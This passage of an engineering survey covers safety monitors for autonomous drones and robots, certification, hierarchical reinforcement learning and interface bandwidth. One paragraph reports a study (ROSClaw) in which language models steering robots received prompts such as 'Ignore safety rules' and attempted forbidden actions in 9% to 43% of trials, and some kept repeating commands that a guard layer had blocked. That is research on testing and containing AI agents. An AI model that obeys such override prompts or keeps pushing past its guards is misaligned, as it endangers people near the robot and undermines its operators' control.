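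*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the protective function meets level A, current certification practice allows the planner to drop to level C, but no lower. This requires that the developer has not already claimed the same reduction elsewhere in the design, that the monitor detects every failure of the planner in all operating conditions, and that no failure of the planner can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think partitioning can meet the last condition, but they are unsure whether a learned function can meet the others.

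By this analogy, the change increases the number of objectives. The drone previously had four modules at level A, with 284 objectives. It now has three pieces of software at level A and two planners at level C, with 3 × 71 + 2 × 62 = 337 objectives. The benefit is that the hardest objectives now apply to a short program with clear requirements. For a learned planner, some of those objectives may be impossible to meet in a meaningful way. Even level C's requirement to test every statement suits a learned planner poorly, because a single run can execute every statement of the program that evaluates a neural network and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned.

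### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Suppose the planner proposes a path that would take the drone out of its area on 1 flight in 1,000, and the protective function fails to act on 1 flight in 100. If these failures are independent, the drone would leave its area on 1 flight in 100,000. But they may not be independent, just as the failures of Ariane 5's inertial units were not. Gusty wind, for example, could cause errors in both the planner and the braking calculation.

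Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way around this difficulty, which they published in 2012. They replace the second number with the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that could make it fail in service. If p is the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and q is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, then:

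probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ p × q

The system fails only if both the planner and the protective function fail, and the protective function can fail only if it is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault. Whether it contains a fault was settled when its developers finished it, so a planner failure on today's flight does not change the probability that it is imperfect. Engineers can therefore multiply the probability that the planner fails by the probability that the protective function is imperfect to get an upper bound on the probability that the system fails. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect protective function fails every time the planner does.

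If each flight counts as one demand, p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, the drone leaves its area on at most 1 flight in 100,000. To demonstrate that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone, the developer would need about 300,000 flights without a failure. Demonstrating the planner's 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such flights, and the developer then has to establish the protective function's 1 in 100 by analysis or proof.

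In this argument, "perfect" means free of faults relative to the right requirements, so proving that the protective function meets a mistaken specification is not enough. Hardware failures need a separate calculation, as do false alarms, in which the protective function stops a drone that was in no danger. The probabilities are also uncertain, and engineers cannot simply multiply their best guesses if their doubts about the two channels have a common source. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone loaded the wrong boundary into both the planner and the protective function. This mistake could defeat both on every flight, so engineers have to add its probability to the bound, which rises from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000.

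Both numbers are hard to justify in practice. No test can measure the probability that a program is perfect, so q is a judgment, though a machine-checked proof can support it. As for p, Fenn and colleagues note that there is no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for machine-learning components. Test flights give an estimate of p only if they resemble later flights, and retraining the planner makes earlier test flights much weaker evidence.

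### A fighter aircraft and three robots

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System applies the Simplex idea with a human pilot as the advanced controller. The Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed it, and it entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When that recovery would barely clear the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

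Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interfering. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. They set the recovery to start so late that an attentive pilot would already have pulled up.

By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft. In 2016, for example, it pulled an F-16 out of a dive after a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn. This record is strong evidence that a late switching rule can work in service, but weaker evidence about unproven planners, because a trained pilot seldom needs rescuing, whereas a faulty planner could push the aircraft to the limit on every flight.

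*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as advanced controllers, with a restricted layer between them and three robots, one wheeled, one four-legged and one humanoid. A model can act only by calling one of eight tools. The layer checks each call against a list of permitted commands and a speed limit, then either carries it out or blocks it and returns the reason. It also logs every attempt.

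Each model had 100 trials on the wheeled robot with prompts such as "Ignore safety rules". GPT-5.2 attempted at least one forbidden action in the fewest trials (9%) and Llama 4 Maverick in the most (43%). Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 14% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31%. The layer blocked about 250 calls in all.

The perfect record is limited evidence of safety because the experiment counted an action as forbidden only if the layer had blocked it. A slow collision with a person would not have counted, since it would have broken no speed limit. Cardenas and colleagues say that the layer is not a formal safety certificate and that avoiding collisions requires further protection. The difference between models is a more useful result. The layer corrected one model almost five times as often as another behind the same interface, so a developer who changes the planner may have to estimate p again even if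 the protective function stays the same.

In 19% of the failed tasks in the log, the model kept repeating the blocked command unchanged, even though it had received the reason for the block. A protective function therefore needs to limit repeated attempts as well as return a reason, so that the baseline controller keeps control once the limit is reached. The models took one to three seconds to respond, in which time the survey drone would travel 12 to 36 metres, so they are too slow to be responsible for emergency braking.

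### Standards and regulators

In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. A 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The standard describes how a trusted monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions can keep a complex function within safe limits. A manufacturer can rely on an industry standard for approval only if the regulator accepts it for the aircraft in question. If the FAA approved F3269 under its proposed Part 108, the survey drone's manufacturer could use it to show compliance.

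The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about the learned part. In guidance from March 2024, it announced that it would at first accept machine learning only in components that contain nothing at the two highest assurance levels. It also ruled out lowering the level of individual items inside such a component. Under these restrictions and the rule that Fenn and colleagues describe, a learned planner beneath a level A monitor can only be at level C.

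EASA lists a monitor with a traditional backup as one way to reduce the risk that remains when developers cannot fully explain a learned component or show that its training was sound. Developers who use one must still do the safety assessment and as much of the other work as they can.

The 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them. A drone that flies itself while its operator watches for alerts belongs to a higher category, "advanced automation". EASA (2026) added this category in June, along with reinforcement learning, in a draft open for comment until 12 August. Binding rules are further off. EASA published its first proposal for them in November 2025, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for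 More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to comments on that proposal. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular kinds of aviation.

Industry committees are also writing a standard for developing learned components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would address the poor fit between DO-178C and neural networks. Slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. That date has passed, and the European committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

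### When the monitor relies on learned perception

The boundary and battery rules use a stored map, a position estimate and a figure for remaining flight time. Obstacles are harder because some may not be on the map. If a crane arrives in the quarry after the engineers made the map, the drone has to detect it, and the obvious detector is a neural network that examines camera images. If the planner and the protective function both rely on that network, neither will detect a crane that it misses. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation would have to add the probability of this as another shared mistake. If the network misses a crane on 1 flight in 1,000, that probability alone is 100 times the original bound of 1 in 100,000.

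Stahl and colleagues do not solve this problem. Their supervisor assumes that its data about surrounding objects are correct. In their example, the race cars get those data by radio, but an object such as a crane is unlikely to broadcast its position.

One partial remedy is for the protective function to check whether the camera images resemble those the network was trained on, and to stop the drone if they do not. EASA considers such a check relatively simple for a few sensor readings but much more complicated for images. Fenn and colleagues add that many programs for detecting unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. Even a perfect check would miss the network's mistakes on scenes that look ordinary.

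Another remedy is to enlarge the box that the network draws around each object, so that the box contains the whole object even when the network has placed it slightly wrong. There is a mathematical proof of how much larger the box has to be, given the errors seen in training. The proof applies only to objects that the network has detected, since an object it misses, such as a crane, has no box to enlarge.

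A separate sensor gives the protective function its own source of information. Fenn and colleagues report an objection from Jha and colleagues that the main system's perception will surely be better resourced than the protective function's. This is a serious problem if the protective function has to identify objects, but it matters less if it only has to detect that something solid is ahead, which a laser or radar rangefinder can do without learned software.

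The protective function makes the drone fly more slowly. At 12 metres per second, the drone has to detect an obstacle 50.5 metres away to keep the same two-metre margin. With a rangefinder reliable only to 30 metres, the stopping formula limits the drone to about 8.6 metres per second, so photographing a strip 1,200 metres long takes 140 seconds instead of 100. The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still. A rangefinder may also miss a thin cable, so engineers would have to mark any power lines on the stored map and treat them as part of the boundary.

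## Dividing knowledge between planners and controllers

A protective function can keep the drone inside its boundary without information about why the planner issued a command. Throughout a robot's software, designers must similarly decide how much information the planner needs about the controller that carries out its commands, and how much the controller needs about the plan. The less the controller depends on the plan, the more of it engineers can check separately. This division of information also affects how well a system learns by trial and error.

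### Three layers and their messages

Many robots have three layers of software. *Cross-Layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (Raïs, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with a decision layer that plans, an executive layer that offers the planner a set of named "skills", and a functional layer that does the low-level work. Certification could be divided in a similar way, and *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes its own three layers for this.

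Raïs and colleagues use the example of a skill called "goto", which moves the robot a given distance:

| From | To | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Decision layer | Executive layer | Request the skill, with a distance; interrupt it |
| Executive layer | Functional layer | Check whether the skill can start; start it; stop it |
| Functional layer | Executive layer | Ready or not ready; success, failure or interrupted |
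| Executive layer | Decision layer | The outcome and the final position |

When a request arrives, the executive layer first checks its own conditions, which are that the robot is standing still and its battery is not critical. It then queries the functional layer, which has more detailed information. This division hides how the wheels turn from the planner and the purpose of the trip from the functional layer. On the survey drone, the mission planner and route planner make up the decision layer, while the state estimator, flight controller and camera payload make up the functional layer. The protective function does part of the executive layer's work by accepting or refusing each path.

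Some properties depend on more than one layer. Raïs and colleagues wanted to prove that their robot cannot go on driving forever, since it has no skill for recharging. They could not prove this with the executive layer's model, because nothing in it links driving to the battery running down. One solution was to add that link to the functional layer's model, with each metre using two units of charge. The other was to leave the functional layer's model almost empty and prove a weaker statement, that if the battery eventually becomes critical and stays critical, the robot eventually stops driving for good. The second model is much smaller, but the battery's behaviour is now an assumption, as in a contract, that someone still has to justify.

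### Checking a rover without its planner

The French laboratory LAAS applied this kind of separation to Dala, a wheeled rover used to rehearse a Mars mission. *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* (Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues, 2013) describes how each module in the rover's functional level offers a few named services. The decision level requests a service and receives a report when the service ends. Modules also publish data in "posters", which other modules can read. The navigation module, for example, has three services for setting it up, one for going to a goal and one for stopping. It publishes a desired speed, which the wheel module reads.

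The engineers expected the hand-written procedures in the decision level to contain mistakes, so they put the safety rules in the functional level:

- The rover may not set off until its navigation parameters and speed have valid settings.
- It may not drive while its high-resolution camera is taking a picture.
- It stops driving before it communicates with the orbiter.
- No device may start using the battery if the total power would exceed the limit.
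- The rover stops if its desired speed is more than ten clock ticks old.

These rules refer only to services, their status and the data that modules share. They therefore apply whatever the planner requests.

Rules that make modules wait can also cause a deadlock, in which the whole robot halts because each module is waiting for another. The engineers looked for deadlocks with a tool called D-Finder. A model of five of the rover's modules has about 3 × 10⁹⁰ states, far too many to examine one by one. D-Finder instead computes a set of states for each component that includes every state the component can reach. It then uses the connections between components to rule out combinations that cannot occur together. If no remaining combination is a deadlock, the system has none. If one is, it may be a false alarm, so the tool has to narrow the sets or check whether the system can reach that combination.

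Checking 13 modules one at a time took between 14 seconds and 14 minutes per module. A newer version of the tool checked the five modules together in about five minutes and found no deadlock in the corrected design.

An earlier design had failed the check because of a safety rule that stopped the navigation module from reading an obstacle map that was too old. The modules shared a clock that could advance only when all of them were ready, so when the navigation module waited for a new map, the clock stopped and the mapping module froze too. The engineers' first correction, which aborted the drive, failed when an abort was already under way, so they needed a second one to remove the deadlock. They found the deadlock without a model of any planner, even though a particular sequence of requests could have caused it.

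The analysis covers how the modules coordinate, but not the code inside them, such as the image processing. It also doesn't establish whether the rover has enough processing power to run the controller that enforces the rules. In a comparison without the safety rules, the new software used about ten times as much processor time as the old, although a mission of four and a half minutes took only about four seconds longer. Bensalem and colleagues think the delay was small because the rover's processors had capacity to spare. The drone might not have that spare capacity, since its flight controller gets 4 milliseconds of processor time in every 20.

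### Feudal reinforcement learning

The rover's engineers decided by hand what each level could know. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) proposed a hierarchy of such programs, in which each manager sets tasks and rewards for the sub-managers below it. The hierarchy is based on two rules.

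The first is information hiding, which works in both directions. A manager receives the state of the world only at the level of detail of its own choices. If the drone's mission planner chooses between strips, it needs the strip the drone is on, but not the drone's position to the nearest metre. A sub-manager is not given its manager's goal. The route planner receives the instruction to fly to strip 7, but not the reason for it. The manager does need the criteria for completing the task and the amount of resources it used, such as time or battery charge.

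The second rule is reward hiding. A manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its order, whether or not this helps with the larger goal. If the mission planner sends the route planner to strip 7, the route planner is rewarded for getting there, even if strip 8 would have been the better choice. It receives nothing for reaching strip 8 by accident, even though the mission benefits. Sub-managers can therefore learn to do their own tasks well before the hierarchy has ever achieved its overall goal.

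Dayan and Hinton tested the idea in a simulated maze of 32 × 32 squares with a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, and assigned a manager to each area. A manager can order a move north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal within the current area. It chooses based on the order it received and which of its four sub-areas the agent is in. With four sub-areas, five possible orders from above and five possible choices, a manager in the middle of the hierarchy has to learn 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 values, however large the maze is.

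A manager updates these values only if the levels below carried out its order, because otherwise it would learn from results that its order had not caused. Dayan and Hinton also needed a time limit for impossible orders, such as an order to search for the goal in an area that does not contain it.

Dayan and Hinton compared the hierarchy with ordinary Q-learning, in which a single learner estimates the value of every move from every square. The hierarchy was slower at first, because the low levels wasted many moves before they learned to follow commands, but it then learned to reach the goal much more quickly. When the goal was moved, the hierarchy was slow to stop searching the old place, but it then explored efficiently because it had already learned to get around the maze. In tests on mazes of different sizes, it overtook ordinary Q-learning sooner when the task was more complex. Dayan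 and Hinton made little effort to tune either method, so the size of the advantage is less certain than the overall pattern.

The division also had drawbacks. At one square, the placement of the boundaries between areas had led the hierarchy to learn to go north although south was better. Each sub-manager also had to learn to carry out every order it might receive, including useless ones. A sub-manager given the higher goal could sometimes take a shortcut, but giving every sub-manager all the information would make each one's problem as large as the whole maze. Dayan and Hinton were more worried that the coarse view might leave out a detail that determines what happens next, which can make a problem insoluble.

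### Learned hierarchies since 2017

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks that played video games. A Manager network set goals and a Worker network chose the moves. Both received the same processed image of the screen, so this version hid less information than the original. It also weakened reward hiding, because the Worker received the game's reward as well as a reward for following the Manager.

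On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, the system solved the first room in fewer than 200 million training steps, while a comparable network without a hierarchy needed more than 300 million. The network without a hierarchy did better on a few games, including *Breakout*, where planning far ahead matters less. A version with strict reward hiding, in which the Worker received only the Manager's reward, did worse than the full system.

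The Manager's goals would be awkward for a safety engineer. Each goal was a direction in an internal description of the game that the Manager had learned. Some goals matched recognisable places, such as a ladder, but retraining the Manager could change what the same numbers mean, even though the format of the interface would stay the same.

Recent systems often use commands that people can read. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained fighter aircraft in a two-dimensional simulation. A commander gives each aircraft an order, and one of two low-level policies carries it out. A policy is the learned rule a program uses to choose its actions from what it observes.

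| Policy | What it observes | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Commander, separately for each aircraft | The aircraft's position, speed and heading; the two nearest opponents; the two nearest friendly aircraft | Escape, or attack one of the two opponents |
| Fight | Its own position, speed, heading and ammunition; one opponent; the nearest friendly aircraft | Turns, speed and when to fire |
| Escape | Its own position, speed, heading and ammunition; the two nearest opponents; the nearest friendly aircraft | Turns, speed and when to fire |

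The commander does not see how much ammunition an aircraft has left, so it can order an aircraft with none to attack. Selmonaj and colleagues also tried a commander that saw three opponents for each aircraft, and commanders that could order an attack but not choose its target. In fights of three against three, the commander's side won this often:

| | Commander chooses the target | Commander chooses only attack or escape |
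|---|---|---|
| Sees two opponents | 63.7% | 53.5% |
| Sees three opponents | 48.2% | 43.3% |

Performance improved with richer orders but fell when the commander had a wider view. In the first column, the wider view also gave the commander another target to choose from, which made its task harder. In the second column, the commander had the same choices with either view, but the wider view still lowered performance by about 10 percentage points. A perfect commander could ignore the third opponent, so the loss probably reflects the difficulty of learning what to ignore. The effect was smaller in three of four comparisons when one network decided for all the aircraft together. Hiding information can therefore make learning easier, but the best amount to hide depends on the learner.

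Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, built a control hierarchy for cars in simulated traffic. Each car's high-level policy selects a skill using only what that car can observe. The low-level policy receives the same observation and the chosen skill. At every step it solves a small optimisation problem for the steering and acceleration, subject to constraints meant to keep the car in a safe state. Both levels have the same view of the traffic, but only the lower one handles the controls and the constraints.

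Ahmad and colleagues then replaced each level in turn. The figures show how many cars reached their destinations:

| Road layout | Full system | Random choice of skills | Trained choice of skills, controller without the safety constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 94% | 0% |
| Intersection | 97% | 86% | 14% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 68% | 0% |
| Bottleneck | 99% | 65% | 0% |
| Toll gate | 99% | 91% | 0% |

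In these tests, a good controller under a senseless planner did far better than a good planner above a controller without the constraints. But the controller in the last column was also of a different type, so the constraints may not explain the whole difference. The failures under random choices include crashes and may include cars that got stuck, so the table does not show how many were dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues prove that the constraints keep the cars safe if the cars start in a safe state and behave as the mathematical model predicts, but the experiments used only an approximate model.

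### Testing every command

Hiding the mission from a controller greatly reduces the number of tests it needs. If the controller receives only a command and its own sensor data, it must respond the same way to the same command in the same conditions, whichever mission produced the command. Engineers can therefore test the controller with each kind of command without simulating the missions that might lead to that command.

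Suppose the drone's flight controller receives its path in ten-second pieces, each with one of 7 speeds, 9 rates of turn and 5 rates of climb. That makes 7 × 9 × 5 = 315 possible commands. Testing each in 20 wind conditions takes 6,300 tests, or 17.5 hours of simulated flight. By contrast, a mission planner with 12 strips to photograph can order them in about 479 million ways.

The response also depends on what the drone was doing when the command arrived. Testing every pair of successive commands would take 315 × 315 × 20 = 1,984,500 tests of 20 seconds each, or about 460 days of simulated flight. A hundred computers simulating in real time could finish in less than five days. Real commands vary continuously, so engineers would still have to argue that the values between the tested ones are safe.

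If the controller also received the list of strips, the tests would have to cover different lists. This matters especially for a learned controller, which may pick up any pattern that helped during training. For example, it might fly faster on the last strip because that earned a higher reward.

Test conditions have to be as varied as those in service. Selmonaj and colleagues trained their fight policy with two aircraft on each side. In larger and more uneven fights, they noticed that aircraft given the same command to fight sometimes fled, even when they outnumbered their opponents.

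### Perfect obedience to a mistaken command

A controller that passes all these tests can still carry out the wrong order. Suppose the operator enters the wrong coordinates for strip 9, so the strip covers ground the drone has already photographed. The route planner finds an efficient path, the flight controller follows it to within a metre, and each reports success. Reward hiding would train a learned sub-manager to behave this way. A monitor that rejects unsafe commands would not catch the mistake, because the path is safe.

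Tests of the lower levels cannot find this mistake, so engineers still need some tests of whole missions. The manager needs evidence about the result as well as a report that the task is complete. On the drone, the mission planner could compare the area covered by the photographs with the area the customer ordered. But the camera payload would then have to send data to the planner, which the restricted design avoided.

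Designers can also limit the decisions a learned manager can make. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a company's system in which learned models in the planning, action and navigation layers propose actions. A set of explicit rules checks every consequential action, and a validated physical model makes the final decision. They report that the hierarchy coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, though they consider their results in fluid dynamics and space operations stronger evidence. Such checks can reject an action that breaks a physical limit, but they would not stop a second visit to the wrong strip unless someone had written a rule against it.

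### Sharing information only during training

A policy can learn from information that it will not have in service. Selmonaj and colleagues did this with two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an aircraft's actions from that aircraft's own observations. The critic sees the observations and actions of all the aircraft involved and estimates how well things are going. The critic helps train the actor, but the aircraft does not need it in flight.

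For the fight policy, they compared this arrangement with two alternatives. A single network that saw and controlled everything did worse in both training and evaluation. Separate networks that learned from their own observations did about as well in training but worse in evaluation. Sharing information during training therefore helped, even though each aircraft later acted on its own observations.

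The critic does not widen the range of inputs that engineers have to test, because that range depends on what the controller receives in service. But training components together can create dependencies that do not appear in any run-time interface. For example, the air-combat commander learned to work with particular fight and escape policies. If engineers replace the fight policy with a better one that accepts the same orders, the commander's learned behavior may no longer suit it.

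The order of training affects how much test evidence engineers can keep. Selmonaj and colleagues trained the low-level policies first, then froze them while the commander learned. Tests of a frozen policy remain valid when the commander changes, as long as the commander's orders and the flying conditions stay within the tested range. Ahmad and colleagues trained both levels together and gave the lower level part of the higher level's reward, so engineers could test the final controller only after training ended.

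Their skills can also be reused without retraining. They trained skills at an intersection, then trained a new high-level policy to use them in merging traffic and at the roundabout. The success rate was 96% in both, compared with 99% for skills trained on those roads. A developer who can accept that loss could keep a tested set of skills and retrain only the planner, although new roads may still put the skills in situations the old tests did not cover.

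## How restricting messages saves bandwidth

A controller that receives only a command is easier to test than one that also receives the mission. Sending only the command also uses less bandwidth. The saving hardly matters on some links, but on others the system can't work without it.

### Pixels or a list of obstacles

Suppose the survey drone gets a forward-facing camera to detect obstacles that are missing from its map, such as a newly arrived crane. The camera takes colour pictures of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 30 times a second. At 24 bits per pixel, sending them uncompressed to the route planner takes

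1920 × 1080 × 24 × 30 ≈ 1.49 billion bits per second

The camera module could instead detect the obstacles itself and send a list. Each entry might use 64 bytes for the obstacle's position, size, speed and type, and for the detector's confidence. A list of 50 obstacles, sent ten times a second, takes

50 × 64 × 8 × 10 = 256,000 bits per second

That is about 5,800 times less, and the pixels become one of the camera module's secrets.

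Many vehicles connect their computers through a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, a shared pair of wires that carries at most 1 megabit a second in its classical version. The uncompressed video would need about 1,500 such buses. The list fits on one, but sending it takes more than the 256 kilobits a second needed for the data alone. A classical CAN frame holds at most 8 bytes of data, and addressing, error checks and padding can bring the whole frame to 135 bits. Each list fills 400 frames, so ten lists a second can take up 540 kilobits, more than half the bus's capacity.

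Compression might reduce the video to about 5 megabits a second, because neighbouring pixels and successive pictures are usually similar. The video would then need about 20 times as much capacity as the list. A good radio link could carry either, but the video would still need five times the capacity of the CAN bus. Compression also takes time, and one lost packet can spoil several pictures, because the encoder describes most pictures by how they differ from others. The list's drawback is that the planner cannot use it to find anything the detector missed.

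### The least a controller needs

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum amount of data a controller needs. Suppose an uncorrected error in the drone's motion grows by a factor λ between samples, and the controller knows only that the error lies in a range of width w. By the next sample, the range has grown to λw. A message of R bits can pick out one of 2ᴿ equal parts of that range, which reduces the width to λw/2ᴿ. This is smaller than w only if 2ᴿ is greater than λ, so R has to exceed log₂ λ. Controlling an error that doubles with every sample therefore takes more than one bit per sample.

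A machine can have several independent patterns of error, each with its own growth factor, or eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is unstable if its magnitude is above 1. For linear systems without noise, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains, the minimum is the sum over the unstable eigenvalues:

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ| bits per sample

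Errors that die away by themselves add nothing to the sum.

Suppose that every 20 milliseconds one of the drone's errors grows by 10% and another by 5%, while the rest die away. The minimum data rate that can keep the drone stable is log₂ 1.1 + log₂ 1.05 ≈ 0.21 bits per sample, or 10.4 bits a second. In principle, one bit every four samples would be enough, but one every five would not. Sending a 64-byte state estimate at every sample uses 25,600 bits a second, roughly 2,500 times the minimum.

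Little of that difference is waste. The theorem guarantees only that the errors stay within some limit, which may be far wider than the five metres in the flight controller's contract. It also assumes that the controller has an exact model of the machine. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) extends the theory to approximate models, where the messages must also compensate for errors in the model. Packaging adds to the difference too, since a CAN frame needs at least 55 bits to deliver one useful bit.

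*The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that an average rate sufficient for a noiseless link is not enough for a noisy one, because the effect of a mistake about an early bit grows along with the error that bit describes. The receiver's uncertainty about each old bit must therefore shrink faster than the error grows. The link must meet a separate requirement of this kind for each unstable eigenvalue.

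The theorem applies to stabilising a machine. It gives no minimum message size for recognising a crane or choosing a route, so for those tasks engineers have to measure how much performance drops when messages are smaller.

### Delay on a shared bus

A lightly loaded bus is also easier to analyse. When several computers on a CAN bus have something to send, the frame with the highest priority goes first, but it cannot interrupt a frame that is already on the wire. In simplified form, the longest time w that a message may have to wait is

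w = B + Σ ⌈w / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

B is the time taken by the longest lower-priority frame. The sum covers every other message j of higher or equal priority, which takes time Cⱼ to send and recurs every Tⱼ. The brackets mean rounding up. The wait appears on both sides because more urgent messages can arrive while a message waits, so engineers start with a small value and repeat the calculation until the answer stops changing.

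Suppose a larger version of the drone has its modules on separate computers, joined by a CAN bus. The state estimate has a lower priority than the obstacle list and the motor commands. The motor commands take one frame every 5 milliseconds. Each frame lasts up to 0.135 milliseconds, so the 400 frames of a full obstacle list take up to 54 milliseconds. The state estimate may then have to wait about 56 milliseconds, although the state estimator's interface guarantees a new one every 20 milliseconds. If the camera module sends only the five nearest obstacles, the longest wait falls to about 6 milliseconds.

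Engineers could instead give the state estimate priority over the list, which would cut the estimate's wait to about 0.3 milliseconds even with all 50 obstacles, but they would then have to recalculate the delays of the list and every lower-priority message. They also need an upper limit on the size of each message. A list of at most 50 obstacles has one, but the size of compressed video varies with the scene unless the encoder caps it.

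### Trucks without drivers

Truck makers already hide information partly to save bandwidth. In *Challenges in architecting fully automated driving* (2016), Mohan, Törngren and colleagues, from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the truck maker Scania, describe how manufacturers put related functions on separate subnetworks to prevent unintended interactions and make good use of CAN's limited capacity. Much of the data inside a subnetwork therefore never reaches the network that spans the whole vehicle.

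A human driver can manage without that data because they can feel a flat tyre and smell smoke. An automated driving system needs extra sensors or detailed reports from the vehicle to detect the same faults. Mohan and colleagues compared five ways of adding an automated driving system, from a robot in the driver's seat to a new vehicle design. They warn that sending the extra detail "may stretch the capabilities of the existing network topology" and could force manufacturers to redesign the vehicle-wide network. Connecting the driving system directly to every subnetwork would avoid the shared network but cause severe cabling problems.

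Some experienced engineers prefer to spread the driving system through the vehicle in tiers. Each tier turns the commands it receives into more detailed ones for the tier below, and reports upwards only what the tier above needs. This is the engineers' assessment, and they did not measure the load on any truck's network. It suggests that a module's location can matter as much as how its messages are defined, because a module close to the raw data can summarise the data before it reaches a shared bus.

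### What cooperating vehicles send each other

The best measurements of what is lost by sending smaller messages come from cooperative perception, in which vehicles and roadside units share what their sensors detect. This lets a car learn about a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. The sender has three main options: send raw data, usually a point cloud from a laser scanner (lidar); send learned features, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes for each patch of ground; or finish the detection itself and send a list of objects.

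*CoSDH* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on simulated traffic and on recordings from real intersections. The scores below are average precision, which combines how many objects a system finds with how many of its detections are right. A detection counts as right only if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least 70% of their combined volume.

| What each partner sends | Simulated: megabits per second | Simulated: score | Real: megabits per second | Real: score |
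|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 67.2% | 0 | 55.5% |
| Object lists | 0.2 | 87.2% | 0.2 | 50.5% |
| Raw lidar data | 83.1 | 89.0% | 50.2 | 59.2% |
| All features, uncompressed (CoAlign) | 2,640 | 92.6% | 1,969 | 63.1% |
| Selected features (Where2comm) | 48.7 | 91.4% | 172.3 | 60.2% |
| Selected and compressed features, plus object lists (CoSDH) | 13.4 | 93.0% | 7.1 | 63.9% |

In simulation, sharing object lists gave most of the benefit of sharing raw data for about 1/400 of the traffic. On the real recordings, sharing object lists made detection worse than no cooperation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to simple merging, in which a partner's doubtful detections added objects that were not there and its badly placed boxes replaced better ones. Their own system ignores a partner's uncertain detections and gives less weight to the rest. The interface should therefore include the sender's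 confidence in each detection, because the receiver cannot do this without it.

Uncompressed features needed 30 to 40 times as much capacity as the raw data from which the network computed them. Processing data before sending it therefore saves bandwidth only if someone also decides what to leave out.

In *Where2comm* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2022), each vehicle estimates where objects are likely to be and sends features only for those places. It also sends a map of where its own view is poor, so that its partners can send what it lacks in the next round. The system matched the performance of earlier ones with 55 times less data on one dataset and more than 100,000 times less on another. These ratios are so large partly because the earlier systems sent complete feature maps and Hu and colleagues left out any further compression.

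Later systems restrict messages further. Xu and colleagues noticed that a vehicle may have low confidence about a place simply because it is empty, so their system requests data only where the lidar returned few points. *HydraCollab* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) switches between sending features and sending object lists. It used 41% and 26% of Where2comm's bandwidth on two datasets, with slightly better accuracy.

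In *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement*, Yazgan, Mueller and Zoellner (2026) send a coarse description of the whole scene and use the remaining bytes for detail where it should help most. On the same real intersections, messages of 1.87 kilobytes scored 60%, compared with 58% for complete features of 6,291 kilobytes. At ten messages a second, the smaller messages need about 150 kilobits per second, less than the drone's list of obstacles. Yazgan and colleagues caution against concluding that compressed data is better in general.

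Another test shows that the receiver in a small interface must be able to distinguish places where there is nothing from places the message left out. With a limit of 1 kilobyte, the messages carried only detail, without the coarse description. The score fell from 59% to 29% when the receiver treated the missing places as zeros, but only to 54% when the message marked which places it covered.

Small differences in these scores mean little. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (Zhao, Tang and Zhang, 2026) reports that retraining one system from a different random starting point changed its score by about a point. It also reports that cooperation adds 7 to 15 points on real data, although the researchers' own improvised test, which used a shorter range and merged all object types, had shown a gain of only 1.6. In one set of recordings, the vehicle had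 no partner within range in 27% of frames, so it still has to be safe alone.

Sharing features also normally requires every vehicle to use the same feature-extracting network, as *SimBEV2X* (2026) points out, and accuracy drops sharply if the networks differ. In Parnas's terms, the interface exposes a secret, the network's internal representation, so a manufacturer cannot retrain its own network without affecting other manufacturers' cars.

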